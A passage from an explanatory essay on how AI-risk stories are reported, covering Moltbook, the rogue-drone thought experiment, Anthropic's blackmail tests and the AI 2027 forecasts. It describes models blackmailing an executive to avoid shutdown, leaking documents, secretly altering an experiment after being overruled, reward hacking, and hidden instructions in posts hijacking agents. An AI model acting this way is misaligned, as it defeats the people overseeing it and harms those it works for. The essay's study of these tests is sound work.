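Other results do not depend on guessing who typed what. Li found that 93.8% of comments replied directly to a post, and longer conversations were rare. When one agent commented on another's post, the other reciprocated about 1% of the time. Four accounts, apparently working together, wrote nearly a third of all the comments, almost all on one day. *Mind Viruses* (2026) tracked a chain message that told agents to repost it and save the instruction in their memory. Seven accounts posting in sync produced most of the copies. Some other agents obeyed, but they stopped once the seven did, whereas a self-spreading idea should have continued.

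### When the correction goes too far

Some of the debunking was also overstated, with a finding about many viral comments repeated as a claim about nearly the whole site. Schneier (2026), in *On Moltbook*, quotes MIT Technology Review's report that people posing as bots wrote many of the viral comments, and that even the bots' own posts were "more puppetry than autonomy". Business Today (2026) wrote that humans had written "the most dramatic posts", and quoted an executive who said MIT Technology Review had confirmed that "posts on Moltbook were fake".

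There are good reasons to think machines wrote much of Moltbook. Platformer reports that the blogger Scott Alexander connected an agent to the site and found that its posts resembled the other posts there. Claude, the Anthropic model behind many of the agents, was already known to drift into talk of consciousness when two copies converse. In Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook*, a collection of early posts, Alexander also found a Reddit comment, written months earlier by one agent's owner, that confirmed the agent's story.

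But even if an AI agent wrote a post, that does not show it intended what the post said. A language model trained on Reddit and science fiction can write a convincing manifesto because its training data included many, and the agent's owner can ask for one. Investigators would need evidence that agents pursued the goals in their posts without being told to, and the viral screenshots contained no such evidence.

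### Why people believed them

Each story gave readers a scene they could picture and repeat in a sentence. In one, a drone kills the man who keeps saying no. In the other, bots notice that humans are watching and look for somewhere private to talk. Readers could understand both without knowing anything about machine learning, and each fit in a headline or a screenshot.

The speakers also seemed well placed to know. Hamilton would probably have heard about such a test through his job, so it was reasonable to trust him until he corrected himself. Karpathy knows a great deal about language models, but that gave him no special ability to tell who had typed a particular post.

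Coverage of the drone story also drew on fiction. The society's editors mentioned Skynet, and the War Zone compared the story to Terminator and WarGames. On Moltbook, familiar stories may have shaped both the posts and the reaction to them. Fortune (2026) points out that the agents' training data included human messages from sites such as Reddit, where people often suggest moving to a private chat, so bots that asked for a private channel may just have been imitating them.

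Timing probably helped too. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who writes about military AI, told DefenseScoop that a year earlier the drone story might have interested only a few niche communities. The story came after months of public warnings, and the War Zone's report quoted the March pause letter. Some people who spread the Moltbook posts also had something to sell, including messaging apps and a cryptocurrency whose price rose by 1,800%.

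All of these explanations came after the fact. Many vivid stories from credible people attract no attention, and two stories that did cannot show which feature mattered most.

### Whether corrections work

Experiments give more reason for hope than Shanahan did, at least for people who read the correction. In *The global effectiveness of fact-checking*, Porter and Wood (2021) tested 22 fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and Britain. Reading a fact-check reduced belief in the false claim by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, while seeing the false claim had raised belief by less than 0.07 points. Most effects were still detectable more than two weeks later.

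The benefit does not always last. *The ephemeral effects of fact-checks on COVID-19 misperceptions* (Carey, Guess and colleagues, 2022) found that fact-checks reduced false beliefs about the pandemic in the United States, Britain and Canada, but that the improvement had disappeared when researchers questioned people again, even among those who had read several fact-checks. The two results may differ because people hear some false claims repeatedly after reading the correction. If so, the illusory truth effect suggests that a story that dies down quickly should be easier to correct permanently than one that keeps returning.

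A false claim can also keep influencing people's reasoning after they accept that it is false. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction*, combined 32 studies and found that corrections left a small part of the original effect in place. Corrections worked better when they were coherent and came from the source of the false claim. They were less effective when that source was credible, when people had encountered the claim several times, or when the correction came late.

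By these standards, the drone correction had a good chance of working. Hamilton withdrew the claim himself within a day of the first headlines and gave a simple alternative account of what he had meant. But the claim was harder to correct because he was a credible source and many people had already seen it repeatedly. Moltbook had no single source who could retract anything. Its correction was a set of partial findings about thousands of posts, and the conclusion that many but not all of them were fake is harder to remember than a claim that all were fake or all were genuine.

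Experimenters make sure that participants read the correction, but a news reader may never see it. If a fact-check reaches only a tenth of the original audience, it will leave most false beliefs in place even if it persuades everyone who reads it. The missing figures on reach therefore matter as much as the size of the effect.

### A real problem and a false report

In the drone story's defense, it illustrated a known problem. Engineers often train a system by rewarding it with points, and the system may earn them in a way nobody wanted. Scharre gives the example of a program learning to play Tetris that paused the game just before the last brick fell so that it could never lose.

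The same logic applies to the drone. In this invented version, the drone can strike ten missile sites worth 10 points each, and the operator forbids three of the strikes. After the drone first kills the operator, the designers add a 50-point penalty for doing so.

| What the drone does | Score under the first rules | Score with the deduction |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys the operator | 70 | 70 |
| Kills the operator and strikes all ten sites | 100 | 50 |
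| Destroys the tower and strikes all ten sites | 100 | 100 |

Under the first rules, the drone scores higher by killing its operator than by obeying. Deducting points for killing the operator fixes that, but the drone can still get the highest score by destroying the tower to escape control. Penalizing each bad strategy works only if the designers anticipate all of them. This lesson is valid, and Hamilton was right that it can be learned without a simulation.

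The table shows which action would score highest, but not that a drone would find that action in training or that the Air Force had built one able to fire without permission. A real test could have supplied evidence on those points. Scharre said that such surprises rarely involve a system that understands its situation and turns on its controller, and more often come from a system taking instructions literally or finding a loophole in the scoring. A thought experiment can explain a danger but cannot show how likely it is, because the person telling the story decides what the drone does. Readers who believed the first report therefore had good reason to worry more, and equally good reason to drop that added worry when Hamilton withdrew it. They could keep any concern based on the general argument or on tests that researchers actually ran, such as Anthropic's later blackmail test of Claude.

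Moltbook's coverage is easier to defend in one respect, because investigators did find a danger there. Wiz obtained private messages that included passwords to other services, as well as 1.5 million access tokens, each of which would have let an outsider take over an agent's account. OpenClaw agents could also read their owners' data, take in text from strangers and send messages out. Nolan reports in *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots* (2026) that security researchers called this combination a "lethal trifecta", because a stranger could hide instructions in a post and trick an agent into handing over its owner's files.

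This danger comes from people hijacking agents, not from agents conspiring against people, and it would be just as serious if every agent on the site had been obedient. In The Verge's *Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots*, Stewart said that scheming by AI is "a real thing that we should care about", but he also showed that some of the most popular examples of it were advertisements. The security flaw also weakens the case for machine intent. Wiz found that anyone could edit any post on the site, and demonstrated this by changing one, so until the repair on 1 February a genuine screenshot could not prove that an agent had written the words in it.

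## The Claude blackmail test, from laboratory report to headline

Colonel Hamilton's rogue drone existed only in a thought experiment. Two years later, Anthropic actually ran a test with a similar plot, in which an AI model could harm the person standing in its way. The company described how its researchers had produced the result, so anyone can check which details the news coverage kept.

### What Anthropic did

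In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, then its most capable model, with a 120-page system card. Three paragraphs of the card describe what Anthropic called "opportunistic blackmail". Testers told the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company and to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. They then gave it emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an extramarital affair. In many runs, the model threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

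Anthropic reported that the model strongly preferred milder methods, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers, so the testers built a scenario in which it could only blackmail the engineer or accept replacement. Extreme actions of this kind were "rare and difficult to elicit" in the finished model, though more common than in earlier models, and they did not seem to reflect how it behaved in ordinary use. Anthropic concluded that its concerns about the model did not amount to a major new risk.

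The blackmail attracted so much attention that in June Anthropic published a longer study, *Agentic Misalignment*, which tested 16 models from several companies. Each model played "Alex", an AI that handled email for a fictional company called Summit Bridge. Alex learned that an executive, Kyle Johnson, planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. To rule out Alex's other options, the researchers implied that colleagues had already failed to change Johnson's mind, that nobody could reach the chief executive or the board in time, and that Johnson's likely successors agreed with him. They also revised their prompts repeatedly to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave.

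### What the percentages measure

The most quoted figures, 84% from the system card and 96% from the study, are the shares of simulated runs in which Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail. Neither figure measures how often the model blackmails its actual users, and in June Anthropic knew of no real case involving any company's model. The rate also changed a great deal with the details of the scenario.

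| What Claude Opus 4 faced | Share of runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| System card: replacement by a more capable model with the same values | 84% |
| Study: replacement, plus an assigned goal that the company had abandoned | 96% of 100 |
| Study: the same, plus an instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage | 37% of 100 |
| Study: replacement only | 86% of 100 |
| Study: neither replacement nor a conflict over goals | 0% of 100 |

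Other models varied even more. When the models faced both replacement and a conflict over goals, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed at the same 96% rate as Claude, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 at 80% and its older GPT-4o at 15%, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick never blackmailed anyone until the researchers added a little to the prompt. When the researchers removed the conflict and left only the threat of replacement, GPT-4.1's rate fell to zero.

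In another 500 runs, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test. In 64.8% of the runs it said it was in a test, and it blackmailed Johnson in 6.5% of those. In the 21.4% of runs where it said the situation was real, it blackmailed him in 55.1%. Anthropic suggests that more realistic scenarios might therefore produce more blackmail. That is possible, but the groups are based on the model's own answers, so whatever led it to call a scenario real may also have made blackmail more likely. Anthropic adds that a model's written reasoning may not match the process that produces its actions.

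### From the system card to the headlines

On 23 May, the day after the model's release, a Fortune (2025) headline said that it "threatened to reveal engineer's affair to avoid being shut down". The article called the test "fictional and highly contrived" and explained that the model had no ethical options, but anyone who saw only the headline would have thought that a real engineer had received the threat. The headline in The Decoder, a German site that covers AI, also said that the model had "blackmailed an engineer", without mentioning a test. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) was less likely to mislead, because a test can show an ability, and the article mentioned that the emails were fictional.

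PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail* included "84% of rollouts" in its headline. A rollout is one run of a test, but few people who read about video games will know that, and the headline did not describe the test. An article on Notebookcheck, a laptop review site, kept one of Anthropic's main caveats, that drastic acts by the model "remain rare in ordinary contexts".

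PC Gamer's headline contained a second, less obvious mistake. The magazine reported that Claude "engages in strategic deception more than any other frontier model" that an outside tester had studied. The quotation was accurate, but the tester, Apollo Research, was describing an early version of Claude Opus 4 that was never released to the public. Apollo advised Anthropic against using that version at all. Anthropic attributed most of the problem to the early version's readiness to obey harmful instructions, which it later reduced. Anthropic believed the finished model behaved about as well as others on the market, although it had no results from Apollo's tests on that model.

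Anthropic wrote that the "most concerning issues" with Claude Opus 4 were about its willingness to follow harmful instructions, but these received less attention than the blackmail. When testers told an early version to act as a shopping assistant for the dark web, it searched for weapons-grade nuclear material. Anthropic then found that it had accidentally left a relevant set of examples out of the training data, and largely fixed the problem. *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (Goldman, 2025), a Fortune newsletter, quotes only headlines about scheming, blackmail and deception. A model that turns on its owner makes a more interesting story, but one that obeys harmful instructions is arguably more dangerous because such instructions are common.

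Goldman praised Anthropic for publishing the results and worried that frightening coverage would lead other companies to disclose less. The fear is reasonable, but the examples given do not show it happening, because both came before the blackmail story. OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card in April, and Google had published a thin one for Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, weeks after the model came out.

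When the June study appeared, a second article by Fortune (2025) kept the caveat in its text that Anthropic had limited the models' choices. The article also said that models had tried to steal corporate secrets to avoid being shut down. Some may have done so for that reason, but Anthropic ran one version of the test to rule out this motive. In that version, it guaranteed the models that nobody would shut them down, and all 16 still leaked confidential documents in at least some runs.

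Television did better than the headlines. The CBS programme 60 Minutes covered the test in November 2025, and CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* described "an extreme stress test, designed to leave Claude with few options" at a "fake company". Another article from the same programme, *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test*, included the caveat "in a test" in its headline.

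CBS also reported that Anthropic researchers had examined activity inside the model as it read that it faced shutdown, and saw patterns that they identified as panic. CBS told its audience that Claude has no thoughts or feelings, but many people will remember "panic" more easily than that disclaimer. "Panic" is the researchers' label for a pattern of numbers. The label may be useful if the same pattern appears whenever the model writes about frightened people, but it doesn't show that the model was afraid.

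The test also reached policy readers. A columnist at The New Zealand Initiative, a think tank, retold the blackmail story and then a more extreme experiment in which the model could cancel an emergency alert and leave Johnson to die. The column made clear that the information about his predicament was fake. The columnist then uploaded Anthropic's report to Claude, asked it to justify its behaviour, and reported that it recognised potentially lethal risks. Claude's answers could not confirm anything in the report, even though they resemble a confession, because Claude had just been given it. Treating them as a second source is circular citation.

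### A comparison with talking apes

Some of the strongest criticism came from people whose job is to study these dangers. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a paper by twelve researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, compared research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Scheming means the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend.

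A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". Her trainers took this as evidence of real language. The excitement lasted until Herb Terrace, a psychologist who had hoped to prove the same thing with a chimpanzee called Nim, recorded every session and counted the signs. The recordings showed that trainers had been cueing Nim without realising it, and that Nim's longest "sentence" was a jumble of 16 signs asking for an orange. Researchers had remembered the impressive moments without working out how often they would happen by chance.

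Summerfield and colleagues argue that research on scheming relies too much on striking anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and uses words such as "pretending" that assume a human-like mind. They also point out that most of the papers were written by a small, close-knit group of people who already expect very powerful AI soon. One of their examples is a test in which GPT-4 tricked a TaskRabbit worker. The Future of Life Institute had cited this test in defence of its pause letter. People who repeat the story seldom mention that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and did the web browsing because the model could not.

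They object that the designers of the blackmail scenario put the model under heavy pressure and removed the alternatives, so the result is weak evidence of how often a model would resort to blackmail in other situations. They also think an alarming cover story can make an ordinary result look sinister. If researchers told a model to recommend one dessert and then told it that another was better, it might waver between them, and nobody would consider that dangerous.

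This comparison works better for some experiments than for the blackmail study. Anthropic ran control conditions, and no model blackmailed anyone in them. Obedience to conflicting instructions also can't fully explain the results, because Claude Opus 4 still blackmailed Johnson in 86% of runs when it had no assigned goal, and in 37% when it was instructed not to use personal affairs as leverage. The objection about frequency is much stronger, and Anthropic largely accepts it. It acknowledges a possible "Chekhov's gun" effect, in which a model uses the affair because its mention in the story seems to imply that it should be used.

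Summerfield and colleagues offer a related comparison with an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without being inclined to violence. They take seriously the risk that AI could scheme, or even threaten humanity's existence. They want better experiments for that reason, and because newspapers tend to report the results "with great fanfare" and references to Skynet.

### Why testers use contrived scenarios

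Anthropic replies that it found these behaviours only because it looked for them, and that it wants to find such failures before they occur in real use. An invented example shows why ordinary testing might miss them. Suppose that one session in a million presents a model with both a threat and a secret it could exploit, and that the model resorts to blackmail in 84% of those sessions. A tester who samples 10,000 ordinary sessions has less than a 1% chance of seeing any blackmail. If people run 100 million sessions a week, about 84 of them will involve blackmail.

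Constructing a rare situation on purpose is the only practical way to discover in advance how a model might fail in it. But the 84% figure is not a measure of danger, because the number of real cases depends just as much on how often the situation arises, which nobody has measured. In most real offices, the model could also write to somebody else or complain. The test did establish that the safety training of several leading models could fail badly under pressure. This evidence was new and independent, and it gave readers who had assumed such training was reliable good reason to reconsider.

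### Why later models stopped

CBS reported Anthropic's statement that Claude no longer attempted blackmail when the company tested it again. This reassuring news also needed a caveat. Six months later, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provided the details in its account of how Anthropic researchers had reduced the behaviour.

They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of examples of an AI behaving well in scenarios resembling the test. This lowered its average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15% across three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotage of research and framing somebody for a crime. When the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

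With this approach, a model can learn to pass a particular test without improving elsewhere, and the test then no longer gives any warning of misbehavior. Anthropic used scenarios of this kind to train two of its commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell close to zero, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. CBS did not name the model that Anthropic had retested, so its audience could not tell whether the model had improved generally or only on the test.

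Kutasov and colleagues had more success with material that looked nothing like the test, such as conversations in which a person asks for advice on an ethical dilemma and the AI gives a careful answer. Three million tokens of these conversations (a token is a word or part of one) worked as well as about 85 million tokens of practice scenarios, and the model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the blackmail test and related tests, a result the researchers call "not a guarantee of safety". Later models' training data may also have included descriptions of the test, which would make a low score harder to interpret. To avoid this problem, Kutasov and colleagues experimented on models whose initial training had finished before Anthropic published the June study.

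The original failure is now largely fixed, but researchers keep finding others. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed newer models in simulated jobs. In one, an AI assistant at a laboratory has objected to an experiment and lost the argument. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. One other model acted covertly in a single run, and the remaining ten never did in a combined 200 runs. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these results, because they developed the scenario partly by testing it on Gemini 3.1 Pro. They published the transcripts and margins of error, which answers some of the earlier criticism. One of the five researchers works at the UK AI Security Institute. The paper also describes a real incident in which an AI agent published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code.

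### Whether stories about hostile AI make AI hostile

Kutasov and colleagues also tried to explain why Claude had turned to blackmail. They concluded that the cause was mostly Anthropic's safety training, which consisted largely of ordinary chat and did not prepare the model to act on its own with tools such as email. They believe the model therefore treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as such stories usually go. It had most likely learned from science fiction how AIs behave in these stories. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

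This explanation is close to the comparison with an actor. It does not make the behaviour harmless, because a model that plays a blackmailer while connected to a working email account will send a real threat. But if the model learned the plot from people who had predicted that machines would resist being switched off, its behaviour is not fully independent evidence for their prediction.

News coverage simplified this finding as well. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) attributed the claim to Anthropic but dropped "most likely" from the headline. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) quoted those words in the body of the article. Neither headline mentioned the gap in Anthropic's own training. The evidence that fiction caused the behavior was also indirect. In one experiment,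 adding documents about Claude's intended values and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, but such stories might help regardless of what had caused the problem.

In one well-documented case, writing about AI changed a model's behaviour. An early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes claimed to work for Jones Foods, a fictional chicken producer from one of Anthropic's published experiments on deceptive AI. Anthropic found that about 150,000 transcripts from the experiment had entered the training data without the instructions that explained the fiction, and the model had learned the role from them. However, the transcripts were numerous and had a distinctive format, the model imitated them mainly when a prompt resembled them, and Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that they affected the model more broadly.

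To test the idea properly, researchers need to train otherwise similar models on different texts. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, did this with four small language models, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on the same kind of text after filtering out most discussion of AI. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, including invented news reports, research papers and stories, in which AIs behaved badly for one model and well for the other. The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 questions with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, meaning contrary to what its developers would want. A question might offer the chance to avoid shutdown or gain power. They wrote the artificial documents to match 2,671 of these questions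 and held back the other 1,503 to see whether any effect would extend to situations the documents didn't cover.

| What the model read | Misaligned choices, matched questions | Misaligned choices, held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

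Removing discussion of AI reduced misaligned choices on both sets of questions, so what people write about AI seems to matter. But the filter removed neutral and favourable writing along with the hostile, so the result cannot show that warnings or dark stories were responsible. The third model is a more direct test of that, and the effect was weak. Extra stories about bad behaviour raised misaligned choices by six percentage points on matched questions and did not raise them on the others.

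The added text would also fill roughly four million 1,000-word news articles, about a hundred times as many as Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos collected from nearly three years of AI coverage. A few hundred more headlines about blackmail would add very little by comparison. Ordinary web text already contains plenty of depictions of hostile AIs, so a model trained on it may have little left to learn from more of them.

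Companies also train their models further before release to make them helpful and safe. Tice and colleagues did a simple version of this and told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest. The model initially trained on ordinary text then chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one trained on text about good behaviour. The model trained on extra bad examples chose it less often than the ordinary one, perhaps because a habit is easier to train away when a model has clearly learned it. But when the researchers added bad examples only near the end of the initial training, some of the harm lasted.

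These models were far smaller than commercial ones and could not carry out long tasks, so the researchers could only measure which action each one picked, not watch it act. They trained each version only once because of the cost and did not use the more elaborate safety training that leading companies now rely on. It is unknown whether the effect grows or shrinks in a model the size of Claude.

Even if the effect grows, the experiment gives journalists little reason to avoid the subject. Adding examples of good behaviour worked much better than removing discussion of AI, and developers can add them without anyone else having to write less about AI. Developers can also leave harmful material out. After the Jones Foods episode, Anthropic began putting a marker in the transcripts it publishes so that developers can find and exclude them.

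## AI 2027: how a forecast was covered and revised

Anthropic could repeat its blackmail test at any time, but people can check a claim about what AI will do years from now only by waiting, and that tells them little unless the claim includes dates. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) includes many. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published this story about the near future in April 2025.

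In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research. By early 2026 its algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without AI. In 2027 China steals one of OpenBrain's models, AI takes over the research, and within about a year there are systems far better than people at every cognitive task. Staff notice signs that the AI is sabotaging safety research, and someone leaks a memo about the signs to the New York Times. A committee of officials and executives then votes on whether to slow down. In the "race" ending they carry on, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending they switch to a safer method of development, and it works.

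Kokotajlo's team published separate forecasts of computing power, timing, security and the goals AI might have, but the story's dates were not based on them alone. Co-author Eli Lifland says in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the story's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. That median had moved later by publication, but the team made few changes to the timing because moving events to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting, and they still thought 2027 was one of the most likely years.

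### Why the most likely year can come before the median

A scenario is one path among many, and forecasters can find it plausible while giving it a low probability. The mode is the single most likely year for an event. The median is the date by which the forecaster sees a 50% chance that the event will have happened. The invented forecast below shows how far apart the mode and median can be.

| Year in which very capable AI arrives | Chance | Chance by the end of that period |
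|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 20% | 25% |
| 2028 | 15% | 40% |
| 2029 | 12% | 52% |
| 2030 | 8% | 60% |
| 2031–2040 | 20% | 80% |
| Later or never | 20% | |

The most likely year is 2027, but the cumulative probability does not pass 50% until 2029. This forecaster could truthfully name 2027 as the most likely year and still bet three to one against arrival by the end of that year.

Forecasts of AI often have a long tail of late dates because the technology can arrive only a little earlier than expected but can be decades late. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives such forecasts for the full automation of coding. Lifland gave a 10% chance by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% by October 2070.

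The title *AI 2027* gives only the team's most likely year. The blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the team's drafts, announced the scenario on Astral Codex Ten in a post titled *Introducing AI 2027* and subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". In November 2025 the team added a note to the scenario's opening page explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were later.

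### How the story spread

The New York Times profiled AI 2027 when it appeared. Kokotajlo and Lifland discussed it later that month on a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare (Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025, *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report*). Within a few weeks, by the group's own count, almost a million people had visited the website and 166,000 had watched an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In May, Vice President JD Vance told a New York Times columnist that he had read AI 2027. By June, a retelling of it on YouTube had millions of views.

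Vance's remark was newsworthy because it showed that AI 2027 had reached the top of the American government, but he had no new information about whether its dates were right. Yoshua Bengio endorsed the scenario on its opening page as a way to notice important questions, but added that "nobody has a crystal ball". Kokotajlo's record gave readers a better reason to pay attention. In August 2021 he had written a shorter scenario that anticipated American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million, though the team acknowledges that the earlier scenario also got many things wrong.

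### What detail does to a forecast

Lifland told AXRP that a scenario "feels more pressing or real" than an abstract argument and that people are more likely to read it to the end. He thinks Alexander's rewriting probably contributed a great deal to the success of AI 2027. The story also suits journalists, who can retell a theft, a leak and a vote without explaining how neural networks learn.

Every added detail makes a story less likely to come true exactly as written, because one more thing has to happen. The probabilities in this example are invented.

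| Event | Chance, if everything above it happens | Chance of the whole story so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do nearly all AI research by the end of 2027 | 40% | 40% |
| China steals a leading American model | 50% | 20% |
| An employee leaks a warning to a newspaper | 50% | 10% |
| Officials and executives vote to keep racing | 60% | 6% |
| The AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon | 50% | 3% |

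Each step is plausible, but the full story has only a 3% chance of happening. Readers tend to find a story more likely when it includes more steps. In the early 1980s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break diplomatic relations, and asked others how likely the Soviet Union was to invade Poland and a break to follow. The second group gave a higher probability, even though the first group's question covered a break for any reason, including an invasion. The researchers who answered AI Impacts' questions about extinction may have made the same mistake.

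But 3% is the chance of this particular story, not of catastrophe. AI could cause a disaster without a theft, a leak or a biological weapon, so a critic who multiplies the details together and calls the danger negligible also makes an error. Lifland considers the weapon just one possible method, and thinks the outcome is more or less settled once everyone defers to AI systems with the wrong goals. He is much less sure about some other details, such as the AI's specific goals in the story. The team gave those only about 10% or 20%, because any exact guess about them is unlikely to be right.

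A scenario that left out everything improbable would also be unrealistic. Lifland imagines an extraordinary event that has a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always chose the most likely outcome for each month would never include it, but over two years the chance of at least one such event is about 52%. Lifland suspects that the team included too few surprises, though he recognises that each one gives critics something to mock.

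### The attack on the timeline model

In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model behind AI 2027's dates. The team had extrapolated AI's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, had found that this length was doubling every few months.

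Titotal objected mainly to a version of the model in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes 4.05 and the third about 3.6. Infinitely many doublings then fit into 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months. The curve therefore reaches tasks of infinite length in under four years, even if AI can do only a billionth of a second's work at the start. The team had given little justification for the 10% and had not allowed for uncertainty in it.

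AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* rejected most of the criticism. The team argued that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would by definition have an infinite time horizon, so growth in the time horizon must speed up at some point for such an AI to exist. This is a good reason to expect acceleration, but it does not show when it will come, and the forecast depended on the timing. The team conceded that their original reasoning had been underdeveloped.

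The AI 2027 team also admitted to outright errors and paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. Fixing one bug pushed the model's median date for a "superhuman coder" back by nine months. After all the corrections and a few of the team's own improvements, the median under Lifland's assumptions moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of arrival by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The team called this kind of revision normal in a young field. A 30% chance is still high for something so consequential, but readers who had relied on the model's figure had good reason to cut their estimate almost in half, even though there was no news about AI itself.

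### Later, then earlier again

The forecasters used three milestones, which news reports often mixed up. They defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. An "automated coder" exists when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A "superhuman AI researcher" exists when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

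| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI: 2028 | AGI: 2031 | At publication |
| July–August 2025 | AGI: end of 2029 | AGI: 2033 | Later |
| November 2025 | AGI: 2030 | AGI: 2035 | Later |
| January 2026 | AGI: December 2030 | AGI: January 2035 | Little change |
| April 2026 | Automated coder: mid-2028, previously late 2029 | Automated coder: mid-2030, previously early 2032 | Earlier |
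| August 2026 | Automated coder: November 2027 | Automated coder: January 2030 | Earlier |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: likely in 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher: likely in 2027 | Earlier |

The dates in the rows down to August 2026 are medians. Since August, the forecasts have also assumed that nobody deliberately slows AI development, so the later rows are not fully comparable with the earlier ones.

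The first big wave of headlines about a revision followed the release of AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) on 31 December. The new model put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the April model had. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". Inc., an American business magazine, reported that an expert who "Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027" was changing his timeline. He had not predicted that, since in the scenario people die in 2030, and only in one of two endings.

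AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists errors in the coverage. The Guardian, Inc. and the Daily Mirror implied that the team had been confident about 2027. The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror compared the old most likely year with a result based on median assumptions, and presented a date calculated from Lifland's assumptions as Kokotajlo's view. Comparing the old most likely year, 2027, with Kokotajlo's new median, December 2030, suggests a delay of more than three years, but his median had moved by about two and a half years, from 2028. The group accepts some of the blame because it had not prominently displayed its old medians or its new most likely year.

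eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* turned the revision into good news. The article did mention that the new model made no prediction about whether or when AI might destroy humanity, which readers of several other headlines could not have guessed.

Three months later, the forecast dates began to move earlier. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project explained that AI had improved at coding faster than the team expected. AI Productivity, a small trade site, reported the change accurately in *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026), comparing medians with medians and naming the milestone being forecast. The August revision was less newsworthy, since the team began its summary by saying that its timelines "haven't changed much".

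The November revision was much larger. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 and gave a 35–65% chance of AGI before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest among them, had given even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The rest of their title, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", left out both the uncertainty and the assumption that nobody slows down. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* ("Former OpenAI researcher changes his tune", 2026), was more careful, stating in its full headline only that a superhuman AI researcher "may" come the following year.

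### The evidence behind the November revision

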